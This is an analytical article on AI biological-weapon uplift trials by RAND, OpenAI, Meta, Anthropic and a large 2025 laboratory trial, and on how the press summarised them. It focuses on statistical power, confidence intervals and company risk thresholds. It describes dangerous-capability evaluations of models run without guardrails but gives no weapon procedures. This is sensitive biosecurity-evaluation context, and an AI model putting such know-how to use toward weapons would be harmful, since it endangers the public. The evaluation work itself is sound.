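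Gizmodo then joked that "a few percentage points" hardly matter when the outcome is the end of humanity. The Semafor article *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024) repeated the joke but did not give any scores, mention statistical significance or explain what the percentages measured.

The most reassuring account came from The Batch, a newsletter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Its article, *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, correctly reported the experts' and students' gains and noted that they were not significant, but summarized them by calling GPT-4 "no more risky than online search". Both arms of the experiment had internet access, so it measured what GPT-4 added to online search and did not compare the two. The Batch also concluded that GPT-4 gave people no more information than they could have found on the web. A non-significant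 difference cannot establish this, especially when the estimates favoured GPT-4.

DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024) has the most alarming headline, though "maybe" is a fair summary of the statistics. The article is calm, quoting OpenAI's careful sentence that the research-only GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information" and telling readers it is not time to panic yet.

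These accounts could sound so different because the phrase "at most a mild uplift" can be read as reassuring or alarming. "At most" sets a limit, but "uplift" suggests that GPT-4 does help people create biological threats, even if only mildly. The Batch stressed the limit. Gizmodo conveyed both readings, with a headline that ChatGPT probably won't make a bioweapon and a subheading that it makes bioterrorism "a little easier".

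| Account | Headline or main claim | Gains in accuracy | Statistical significance | Who had the GPT-4 without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | "little risk" | "minor increase" | Not mentioned, but quotes "not large enough to be conclusive" | Whole treatment arm (wrong) |
| Gizmodo | "Probably Won't Make a Bioweapon" | 8.8% and 2.5% | Not significant | Whole treatment arm (wrong) |
| The Verge | "only a small chance" | "slightly higher" | Not significant, then significant "overall" | Whole treatment arm (wrong) |
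| Anders | "only makes it slightly easier" | Not given | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| The Batch | "no more risky than online search" | 0.88 and 0.25 points | Not significant | Experts only |
| DailyAI | "could help you make a bioweapon, maybe" | "slight edge" | Not significant | Experts only |

The error in the last column would lead readers of Bloomberg, Gizmodo or The Verge to think that an unrestricted GPT-4 had barely helped the students, but no student had access to an unrestricted version.

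None of the six accounts mentions that OpenAI's study could detect only very large effects. Most report that the gains were not statistically significant, but do not explain that a real gain of the same size would usually have fallen short of significance too.

The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* is a news article of ordinary length, but it reports the study better. It gives the number of participants, the gains in points, the lack of statistical significance and the difference between the two versions of GPT-4, along with OpenAI's doubts about the completeness scores. Its headline implies a broader test than the study ran, and the article also omits the study's low statistical power, but it calls the results preliminary at best.

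### What The Verge made of the footnote

Of the six outlets in the table, only The Verge mentioned OpenAI's footnote about total accuracy. It reported that, according to the footnote, GPT-4 "gave all participants a 'statistically significant' advantage". It then quoted the footnote, where OpenAI wrote that the difference would be significant only if it had assessed total accuracy alone. A careful reader could see that the paraphrase had turned a conditional statement into a finding. The footnote also doesn't mention "all participants".

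The Verge was right that this information should have been more prominent, and it had reason to be wary of a company's study of its own product. But it misunderstood the statistics when it wrote that the "mild uplifts" seemed to apply only when OpenAI adjusted the data in a certain way. The adjustment changed the threshold for significance but not the gains, so the experts' gain is 0.88 points with or without it.

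The Verge also doubted that GPT-4 could give people only a marginal advantage over Google, partly because GPT-4 has full access to the internet. The version in the study had no internet access because OpenAI had switched off browsing for security reasons. This difference might have been a good argument that the study underestimated what GPT-4 could do with better tools, but The Verge used GPT-4's internet access to suggest that OpenAI had played down its findings.

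The next day, a link post with the same title on the personal website werd.io quoted three passages from the article, each followed by a sarcastic comment such as "Ah, superb?" The last passage was the sentence about a statistically significant advantage, but the post left out the quotation from the footnote. Two days after the study came out, the post thus presented as a result what OpenAI had qualified with "would be."

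### Confusing one study with the other

People often read the two studies together, and some mixed up what each had measured. OpenAI treated RAND's scores for plans as a measure of access to information. Walsh made the opposite mistake when he wrote that both studies had found no edge "in developing plans to misuse biology", since OpenAI's participants did not develop plans. He describes both tasks correctly later in the article.

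OpenAI also cited RAND's result to support the idea that public models, with their guardrails, would give less uplift than its research-only GPT-4. That idea is plausible, but RAND did not test an unrestricted model for comparison. The less restrictive model in RAND's study, LLM B, had the lower average.

The LessWrong post whose title says OpenAI's report "also finds no effect" merged the two studies' conclusions too. It opens with RAND's finding of no effect on people's ability to make bioweapons and presents OpenAI's results as similar. Yet the post quotes the "mild uplifts" in full and explains that the study was too small to detect small effects, which makes it more informative about the statistics than any of the six news accounts. Its author later added a note about Marcus's criticism. Readers who saw only the title would have missed the uplifts, the low statistical power and the criticism.

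Another forum post, about pandemic risk, presents the two studies as having opposite results. It cites OpenAI's study as evidence that AI can improve attempts to plan biological attacks, and RAND's as a claim that AI has no effect. Both descriptions are wrong, because OpenAI did not test any plans and RAND could not rule out a moderate benefit.

Mistakes like these were still appearing in the summer of 2026. A literature review on one forum reported that RAND's LLM A had slightly lowered teams' scores and LLM B had slightly raised them. RAND found the reverse, with differences of +0.12 for LLM A and −0.56 for LLM B. RAND's tables may have contributed to the mistake, because they mark decreases with an arrow instead of a minus sign, and the arrows can disappear when someone copies the text.

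The error matters even though neither difference was significant, because it makes the results look like evidence that guardrails work. LLM B answered more freely than LLM A, so with the signs reversed, the permissive model appears to help and the restrictive one to hinder. RAND's actual scores differ slightly in the opposite direction, but the study had too few teams to support either conclusion.

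Walsh's article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* is the most useful of the early assessments because Walsh explains why neither result was final and advises readers to treat both reports "less as definitive insights and more as opportunities to shape future research". But Walsh says that AI gave users no edge before saying that this finding is inconclusive. Walsh could have written in about as many words that neither study could show that AI gave users an edge, which would not have needed correcting.

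### Why one became "no uplift" and the other "mild uplift"

The direction of the results must partly explain why the two studies were described differently. RAND's teams did slightly worse with an LLM, by 0.22 points, while OpenAI's experts and students both did better. It would be odd to call a negative difference a mild uplift. But direction can't be the whole explanation, because RAND had positive differences too.

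Both studies found a gain of 0.88 points. RAND found it in the operational feasibility scores of teams using LLM A, on a 9-point scale, and OpenAI found it in experts' accuracy scores, on a 10-point scale. Mouton and colleagues wrote that the RAND gain "might be attributable to random variation" and left it out of their key findings, while OpenAI called its gain a mild uplift and put it in the overview.

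Some of this contrast is justified. RAND's figure came from four teams in each group and was only one part of the combined viability score, which RAND had named as its main measure. OpenAI's figure came from 25 people in each group and would probably have been statistically significant if it had been the only test. Still, the comparison suggests that a positive figure is reported as "uplift" only if the researchers call it that.

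The researchers' choice of words is the explanation with the most direct evidence, because the coverage repeats their wording. DailyAI opened its article on the RAND study by saying that LLMs "do not meaningfully increase the risk", which is almost identical to the title of the press release. Headlines about the OpenAI study replaced OpenAI's "mild" with "little", "small", "slight" and "slightly", and Bloomberg, Gizmodo and Semafor quoted the words "at most".

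RAND and OpenAI could each have described their results in the other's terms just as accurately. OpenAI could have led with "no statistically significant difference", which was true and appears in its report. RAND could have written that LLMs gave at most a modest improvement, since the upper end of the 95% interval calculated from its scores is only 0.8 points. The public would then probably remember OpenAI's study as the one that found no effect.

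It is less certain why OpenAI and RAND described their results differently. OpenAI was more worried about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm, which would explain why it drew attention to a gain that was not statistically significant. RAND treated the question as one about the limits of LLMs' abilities and interpreted its null result as a sign that planning was beyond them. These ideas appear in the two reports, but neither report explains how the researchers chose the wording of its summary.

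Commentators' expectations clearly affected the tone of their coverage. The Batch welcomed OpenAI's result as an "antidote" to fears spread by "AI alarmists"; Ng had similarly told the US Senate that fears of catastrophe were overhyped. Gizmodo suspected that OpenAI, under pressure from politicians, wanted to calm people down, and The Verge thought the study played down the strength of the company's own chatbot. Lizka, who had passed on earlier warnings about AI and bioterrorism, thought it important to publicise a negative result too.

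But there is little evidence that expectations produced the labels. The Batch and Gizmodo had opposite attitudes to OpenAI's study, yet both described the gains as slight. Expectations may have mattered more for RAND's study. After the alarming headlines of October 2023, "no effect" may have made a better story than "too few teams to tell", and DailyAI did present the final report as a reversal. This is a guess, because nobody tested how the result would have been reported without the earlier coverage.

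### A fair sentence for each study

A fair summary needs the estimate, the uncertainty and the scope. For RAND, it could be:

> A test of two LLMs from the summer of 2023, with guardrails in place, compared eight teams that had an LLM with four that had only the internet. The LLM teams' attack plans scored 0.22 points lower on a 9-point scale, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 1.3 points to a gain of about 0.8.

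And for OpenAI:

On five written research tasks, 25 biology experts with an unrestricted research version of GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 1-to-10 scale than 25 experts with only the internet. The difference did not pass OpenAI's strict significance test, and the true gain could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to nearly 2 points.

These ranges are calculations from the figures in the two organisations' reports, and neither organisation published them. The OpenAI range assumes that the company's footnote refers to the experts. The sentence leaves out the students, who gained 0.25 points, because they used a more restricted GPT-4 and an average of the two groups would mix two models.

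These sentences are much too long for a headline, but a shorter version can still be accurate. A headline for RAND's result could be "Small study finds no sign that 2023 chatbots improved plans for biological attacks", and one for OpenAI's could be "Biology experts answered slightly better with GPT-4 in small, inconclusive test". Both leave out the numbers but include the study's small size and what it measured, and neither mentions the risk of an attack.

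## Company trials since 2024: "no significant uplift" and "cannot rule out"

Since the two studies of January 2024, AI companies have used uplift trials to help decide whether to release particular models and with what safeguards. The group sizes they have published were usually about ten people, so the results could fit either a modest effect or a worrying one, and the company has to decide which to assume. In 2024 Meta found no significant uplift from its Llama 3 models and called the risk low. In 2025 Anthropic could not show that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low enough, and released it with stronger safeguards.

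### Meta's trial of Llama 3

Meta described its trial in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical paper it published with the models that July. Teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a biological or chemical attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control arm had the internet. The treatment arm also had Llama 3, which could search the web, run code and consult a collection of several hundred scientific papers. Experts scored each plan on four stages of an attack and settled the final scores with a Delphi process, as RAND's experts had.

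Meta reported "no significant uplift in performance" overall. It found the same when it separately analysed two sizes of the model, and the chemical and biological scenarios. After checking the results with weapons experts, it assessed that there was "a low risk" that releasing Llama 3 would increase the risk of chemical or biological attacks.

The design improved on RAND's by giving the model better tools and including some participants who were closer to the untrained attackers people worry about. But Meta did not publish the number of teams, their scores, a p-value or a confidence interval, so nobody outside Meta can calculate how large a benefit from Llama 3 the study could have missed. RAND's published team scores allow that calculation for its study. The omission is odd because the same paper gives the number of volunteers (62) in a similar test of cyberattacks.

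Meta mentioned a preliminary study with "a robust power analysis ensuring that our sample size was sufficient". Whether a sample is sufficient depends on the size of the effect the study is meant to detect, and Meta gave neither that effect size nor the study's power.

The separate analyses are less reassuring than they seem because each includes fewer teams. If the whole trial had 80% power to detect some effect, and half the teams worked on biological scenarios, an analysis of that half alone would have only about 51% power to detect the same effect, by standard formulas.

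Meta also released Llama 3's weights, so anyone could download the model and try to train away its guardrails. Because Meta could not recall the weights if a later study found a danger, it had reason to publish more of its evidence than usual. But it did not even state whether the version of Llama 3 that participants used refused dangerous requests, a factor that had made a big difference in RAND's study.

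Meta's language has since changed. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026), Meta wrote that its new model had performed so well that "we cannot rule out the possibility" of a substantial contribution to a chemical or biological threat. It rated Muse Spark "high risk" without safeguards, and released it after adding refusals and monitoring that it judged sufficient to reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) kept the "high risk" rating for the updated model.

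Meta's two conclusions rest on different evidence. Muse Spark is far more capable than Llama 3 and scored well above experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting, but those tests measured the model alone. Meta's overview of its chemical and biological evaluations lists no comparison of people with and without Muse Spark, so the report contains no measured uplift to compare with the Llama 3 result. High scores on such tests are also weak evidence of danger, although a low score might once have ruled it out. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk had quickly become saturated.

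Meta also changed its threshold. An earlier version of its safety framework defined high and moderate risk by how much uplift a model provides. For Muse Spark, Meta asked whether the model *could* substantially contribute to a threat, which is a much easier test to meet. A "high risk" rating was also easier for Meta to accept in 2026, because Muse Spark runs on the company's own servers, where it can filter users' requests. Meta's assessment assumes that users have no access to the weights.

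### Claude Opus 4 and "unable to rule out"

Company trials with people were rare by 2025. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one such trial for Anthropic and none for six other companies, including Meta and OpenAI. The institute apparently counted only trials of recent models, since Meta and OpenAI had each run one in 2024.

Anthropic published its trial in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. A system card is a company's report on how it tested a model. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without guardrails. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

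| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. Under the thresholds Anthropic had set, an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 times or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk.

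Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was therefore in the acceptable range, but Anthropic wrote that the result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is the company's name for a higher level of safeguards, meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use weapons of mass destruction.

Anthropic said at the time that its policy requires the stronger safeguards if a model reaches this threshold, and also if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. For Opus 4, the safeguards included automatic filters that screen conversations for weapons-related requests and tighter security around the model's weights. The company said it might remove these safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

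Meta asked whether its trial had shown that Llama 3 helps and, when it had not, called the risk low. Anthropic instead asked whether its trial had shown that Opus 4 does not help too much. A very small trial will usually show neither, which leads to an ordinary release under Meta's approach and to extra safeguards under Anthropic's.

Anthropic relied on other evaluations as well as the trial. Experts who questioned Opus 4 judged that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, and the model scored 0.83 on a long virology task where anything above 0.80 counted as a warning. However, on a set of questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on only 17 of 33, and the threshold was 27.

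### What "2.53 times" leaves out

The system card does not explain what "± 13%" means. It could be the standard deviation of individual scores, half the width of a 95% confidence interval, or the standard error of the average. The table shows what each interpretation would imply for Opus 4. These calculations, which are not Anthropic's, assume that each group had nine people and that each person wrote a separate plan.

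| Meaning of "± 13%" | 95% interval for the gain (percentage points) | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 25 to 51 | 1.7 to 3.8 |
| Half of a 95% interval | 21 to 55 | 1.5 to 4 |
| Standard error | −1 to 75 | 0.8 to 4 |

For the first row, the standard error of each average is 13/√9, or 4.3 points. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is then

√((4.3/25)² + (4.3/63)²) ≈ 0.19.

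With 16 degrees of freedom, the 95% interval extends 2.12 standard errors each way, so its ends are 2.53 divided by about 1.48 and 2.53 multiplied by about 1.48. In the other rows, the table cuts off some upper ends at a score of 100%, the highest possible.

The third reading is unlikely, because a standard error of 13 points would mean a standard deviation of 39. With an average of 25%, that is possible only if nearly everyone in the control group scored close to 0 or 100%. The gain is clearly significant under the other two readings, so Anthropic, unlike Meta, had almost certainly found an uplift. But all three intervals for the ratio include 2.8, the limit of acceptable risk, so "unable to rule out" was a fair description of the data and "2.53 times, below the limit" would have been misleading.

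A ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. With the Claude group's score unchanged at 63%, if the nine people in the control group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, a shift of little more than one standard error, the ratio would have been about 3.2 and Opus 4 would have been over the limit. If they had averaged 30%, the ratio would have been 2.1.

The ratio also does not measure how good the plans were, since going from 2% to 5% is a 2.5-fold improvement but would still leave people with almost nothing that works.

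Ratios also have a ceiling. The control group averaged 25%, so even a perfect score would have given a ratio of 4, below Anthropic's threshold of 5. The alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, may also have been out of reach. Anthropic does not define the term, but if it means the difference between the two groups' averages, the largest possible value was 0.75. On RAND's 9-point scale, the teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, so even perfect plans would have scored 2.6 times as high, an "acceptable" uplift by Anthropic's limit.

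Whether a model exceeds a limit can therefore depend on whether uplift is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* sets the limit for the quality of attack plans at a gain of 25 percentage points. Opus 4's gain of 38 points was well above that, but its ratio was below Anthropic's limit. Anthropic published both averages, so readers can at least apply either standard.

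Anthropic was less cautious about Sonnet 4, which it said did not meet the bar for ASL-3. The interval for Sonnet 4's ratio ends at about 2.6 on the first reading of "±", which supports the claim, but at about 2.9 on the second, which does not. The trial also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the one it released. The company had other evidence that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, but by the standard it applied to Opus 4, this trial did not settle whether Sonnet 4 met the bar.

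Anthropic gave the press a simpler account. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, described performance with Opus 4 as "significantly greater" than with Google search or earlier models. The difference from search is probably statistically significant too. Readers cannot check the comparison with earlier models, because the system card gives only a ratio of 1.53 for the previous one, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with no score or margin of error. The decision had also depended on an uncertain result, not the significant one Kaplan described to TIME.

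### OpenAI's warning of June 2025

A month later, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI warned that it expected upcoming models to reach the "High" level of its safety framework. A model at that level could help people with only a little training in a relevant field to produce a biological or chemical threat. The company's models at the time, including o3, were still below that level.

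OpenAI offered no new trial with people as evidence. It said that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon and could not definitively predict misuse. It was investing in laboratory studies with novices but put safeguards in place without waiting for them. OpenAI had not measured the gain it was announcing, which was larger than the one it had measured seventeen months earlier and described as "at most" mild.

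This is a reasonable way to prepare, since safeguards and trials take time. But readers can easily mistake a forecast for a finding. Axios's *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* was mostly careful. It reported that OpenAI was worried about "novice uplift" with known threats, did not expect entirely new ones, and had given no exact date. The headline's "imminent" is Axios's own word, and the article doesn't mention the hard-to-test assumptions.

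### Experts with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has continued to run trials, now with more skilled participants. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, it gave biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders used a 96-point rubric and counted critical failures, out of a possible 18, any one of which would have made the procedure fail.

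Of the 33 participants across the groups, 28 were people. Six had only the internet, ten had the older Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. The other five were runs in which Mythos Preview worked without a human.

People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people with Opus 4.6, and Anthropic reported that their protocols were "significantly better" than the control group's. With six people in one group and twelve in the other, the averages have to differ by more than one standard deviation to be significant. A difference that large is good evidence of some uplift, but the estimate of its size is imprecise. It is also probably too high, because results from small trials are more likely to be significant when chance has exaggerated the effect.

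The system card's text gives no p-value or average score for the comparison with the control group. Accounts of its chart all give an average of 0.64 of the available points for people with Mythos Preview, but differ on whether the control group averaged 0.37 or 0.27. The chart also includes results from an earlier trial with its own control group, which may explain the discrepancy. The ratio is 1.7 if the control average is 0.37 and 2.4 if it is 0.27, so anyone quoting an uplift would need to know which control group it refers to.

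That earlier trial, of Claude Opus 4.5, is another reason to be cautious about results from small groups. People with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than people with the newer Opus 4.6. The newer model may have been less helpful for this task, but the difference could easily have another cause, since each group had ten people and one trial gave them four days to finish while the other gave them three.

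Anthropic had decided that an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures would be notable. Mythos Preview's users averaged well above that, and their best protocol had two. In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario, and graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Anthropic also calls this an uplift trial but describes no control group, and the graders' judgments of how much the model had helped are informed opinions rather than measurements.

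By then Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic training produce known weapons, and CB-2 covers helping expert teams create new and far more destructive ones. Anthropic wrote that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model had crossed CB-1, and applied strong safeguards anyway. It stated that Mythos Preview had not crossed CB-2.

The second conclusion resembles Meta's from 2024, since it rests partly on small trials in which nobody succeeded. Anthropic had more evidence for it, including criticism of the model's scientific judgement from more than a dozen experts who tested it. In June 2026 Anthropic again judged that its newest model, Mythos 5, had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

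In a little over a year, Anthropic went from being unable to rule out CB-1 capabilities to asserting them. In July 2026 it wrote that it would "treat" Claude Opus 5 as having these capabilities, and in a later card for Mythos 5.1 it said "we judge that the model has" them. Reading "cannot rule out" as "has" in 2025 would still have misstated the evidence at the time, even if the later models justified the fear.

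### What the companies stood to gain

All three companies tested their own products and chose what to publish. Meta had an interest in a null result in 2024, because a finding of uplift would have made it difficult to justify releasing Llama 3's weights. The fewer teams it recruited, the more likely it was to find nothing significant. This doesn't show that Meta designed the trial to find no uplift, but outsiders can't check without the missing numbers.

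Warnings can also benefit a company. Saying that a model may be powerful enough to help make weapons advertises its abilities, and announcing safeguards in advance helps the company's reputation. In the Axios article about OpenAI's warning, the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said that more powerful models highlight the importance of a worldwide AI build-out that is "really U.S.-led", which would be good for OpenAI's business.

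The companies' warnings are more believable because they came with commitments that a company seeking only attention could have left out. Anthropic acknowledged that its filters would sometimes block legitimate questions and make the model more expensive to run. OpenAI said it would hold back a model at the "High" level until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risks.

A "cannot rule out" finding gives a company little reason to investigate further. Once safeguards are in place, a larger trial costs money and may not change anything. In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it may analyse a threshold in less detail when safeguards already keep the risk low, because the question is then "less load-bearing for our overall assessment". That makes sense for a company managing its own product, but it leaves outsiders with a series of small trials and no good estimate of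 the uplift. A positive finding at the next threshold would bring new obligations, so the company again has a reason to prefer the answer "not crossed".

Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some results secret. Anthropic withholds certain thresholds and scores because they are sensitive, but shares them with outside testers. Sensitivity doesn't justify leaving out the number of teams, a confidence interval or the meaning of a "±" sign, because none of these would help someone plan an attack.

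## The Active Site laboratory trial of 2025: one result, several true summaries

Company trials usually put about ten people in each group. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a much larger trial. In it, 153 novices did real laboratory work for eight weeks, half of them with LLMs. The trial found no significant difference in how many people completed the core tasks, but people with LLMs did better at most of the individual tasks. Someone could truthfully summarize these results as no significant effect, slightly fewer completions with LLMs, a modest benefit, or no very large effect.

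### How the trial worked

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus LLMs. The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The LLM arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI with the safety filters switched off, so refusals should have hampered these participants less than they did RAND's teams.

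The five tasks were pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA, all standard laboratory skills practised on low-risk materials. Hong and colleagues treated cell culture, cloning and virus production as the core tasks because making a virus from scratch requires all three. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They could try each task as often as they liked.

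The researchers preregistered their primary outcome, the share of people who completed all three core tasks, before participants started work. They registered a detailed analysis plan later, while they still did not know who was in which arm. By then they had replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. They also lowered the pass mark for one core task because they had given participants too little material to reach the original mark. Since the researchers were blinded, they could not have made either change to favour one arm. But a lower pass mark can only add successes, so there might have been even fewer under the original mark.

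Preregistration prevented the kind of dispute that Marcus had with OpenAI over which comparison was the main one. It also makes the result easier to trust, which matters because one funder, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body of AI companies and would presumably welcome a null result. The funders could comment on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

### Nine successes

Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so LLMs may have cut the success rate to about a quarter, or raised it to more than two and a half times, what it would have been. The p-value is high (0.759) because the test was one-sided and the LLM group did slightly worse.

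The two arms had nine successes in total, and the LLM arm would have needed eight of them for a statistically significant result. (Calculations in this section are not the researchers' own unless attributed to them.) If the control arm had still had five successes, the LLM arm would have needed 13, a success rate of 17%. By standard formulas, the smallest effect the trial had an 80% chance of detecting was a tripling of the success rate, from about 7% to about 20%.

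Hong and colleagues had expected the tasks to be much easier. Based on pilot work, they assumed that 18.8% of people would succeed with the internet and 40.4% with LLMs, and calculated that 75 people per arm would give 90% power to detect that difference. After seeing how few people succeeded, they recalculated the power using odds ratios, which compare the odds of success (successes per failure) in the two arms. The trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%, so almost two in three such trials would miss an effect of that size. It had 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, a rise to about 17%.

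A trial with 80% power to detect a doubling would need roughly 250 people in each arm. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, put the cost of that trial at $1.9 million in a post for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and wrote that it took four people more than a year of dedicated work.

The primary outcome was a sensible choice, because failing at one core task would mean failing to make a virus. It was also the outcome the fewest people achieved. Preregistration stops researchers from choosing a flattering outcome after seeing the data, but it doesn't correct for misjudging how hard the tasks are.

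### Cell culture and the intermediate steps

The separate tasks give more information because more people succeeded at them:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Ratio (95% confidence interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
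| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |

The LLM arm did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was significant. The difference in cell culture came closest to significance, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In that group, 80% succeeded with LLMs and 62.5% without (ratio 1.28, p = 0.025).

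The result for all 153 people is more reliable, because random assignment does not guarantee that the people who stay to the end are comparable across arms. If LLMs had kept some struggling participants from giving up, for example, the remaining groups would differ in ability. Any such bias was probably small here, because almost equal numbers fell below the attendance threshold in each arm (12 and 13). The full-attendance result is still useful because it shows what happened among people who had the tools for the whole period.

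Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four secondary outcomes, arguing that each measured a different skill and that a correction would be too conservative. That is reasonable for a reader who was already interested in cell culture, but not for one who picks it out because it has the lowest p-value. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, which neither cell culture result meets. The tests were also one-sided, and a two-sided test of the full-attendance group would give a p-value of about 0.05, roughly equal to the uncorrected threshold.

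Other results also favored the LLM arm. People with LLMs succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02) and typically needed three attempts instead of four. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the LLM arm for every step except the last step of cloning.

Twenty-one out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because these steps are no more independent than the five tasks that Marcus compared to coin flips. Nobody could reach the fifth step of a task without passing the first four, so if a few more people in one arm make a good start, that arm will probably lead at most of the later steps too. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by using a statistical model of how far each person got. Depending on the task, the model gave a probability of 81% to 96% that LLMs helped people get further. That is moderate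 evidence of a benefit, and for the task with the weakest evidence it leaves about a one-in-five chance that there was none.

### What pooling adds

Because so few people completed the core tasks, the researchers also analyzed all five tasks together. This analysis included 279 successes on the separate tasks, 150 with LLMs and 129 without, compared with only nine successes for the primary outcome.

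Pooling the tasks by simply adding up their successes gives the LLM arm a success rate 1.15 times the control arm's, but this figure mostly reflects the two easiest tasks, where the ratio cannot be large. The control arm's success rate in pipetting was 78%, so even a perfect LLM arm would have had a ratio of only 1.29.

Hong and colleagues used a Bayesian model that lets the tasks inform one another. It estimates an effect for each task but pulls each estimate towards the average, especially when the task has few successes of its own. It also allows for some participants being better than others at everything. For a "typical" laboratory task of this kind, the model estimated that LLMs multiply the chance of success by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. (By coincidence, this interval and the confidence interval for the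 primary outcome both end at 2.62.)

For the three core tasks together, the model estimated a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The raw ratio was 0.79, so most of the apparent benefit comes from the other results. Drawing on those results works well if LLMs affect the tasks in similar ways, but it could mislead if they help with some and hinder others. The researchers' observations suggest this may be a problem, because the LLMs gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often gave them wrong answers about cloning.

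The pooled estimate also deserves more caution because the researchers decided on the analysis after seeing the data. They had to choose which tasks to include, how to combine them and which of several models to report, and nobody can know what they would have chosen if the results had been different. They did pick the model by how well it predicted data it had not been fitted to, and the other models gave broadly similar pooled estimates. A new trial that preregistered the same analysis would be a much better test.

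### Four summaries of the same data

| Summary | Evidence for it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| No significant effect | p = 0.759 for all three core tasks | The trial would probably have missed a doubling |
| Slightly fewer completions with LLMs | 5.2% against 6.6% | Two more successes would have put the LLM arm ahead |
| A modest benefit | Pooled ratio of 1.42, cell culture, 21 of 22 steps | The pooled interval includes no benefit, and the analysis was post hoc |
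| No very large effect | Upper limits of 2.62 | For single tasks, the upper limits go as high as 4.43 |

The second summary is the least useful because it describes a difference of one person, and the last is the most useful for judging danger. The interval for the primary outcome runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, so LLMs probably did not raise the success rate by more than about seven points. That is well below the 25-point limit that *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* proposed for an attacker's chance of success. The interval for the ratio also excludes the fivefold improvement that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying effect.

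Like RAND's trial, this one therefore gives more reassurance about large effects than its low power might suggest. But Hong and colleagues did not test their result against a preset threshold of concern, and they note that there is no consensus on how much novice uplift would be meaningful. For cell culture alone, the interval reaches 28 points, so a worrying effect on that skill remains possible.

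### Which accounts kept the uncertainty

In their abstract, Hong and colleagues give both success rates, the p-value, the cell culture result, and the pooled estimate, labelled post hoc, with its interval. They report far more than RAND or OpenAI did in their summaries, but they leave out the interval for the main result and do not mention that the trial had too little statistical power. They conclude that LLMs "did not substantially increase" completion but "were associated with a modest performance benefit". A reader who reads only this sentence gets two findings that sound equally firm and does not learn of the one-in-seven chance that there was no average benefit.

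The discussion section goes a little further, stating that LLM access "did improve cell culture performance". The results on speed support this, but the preregistered comparison of success rates among all participants narrowly missed significance.

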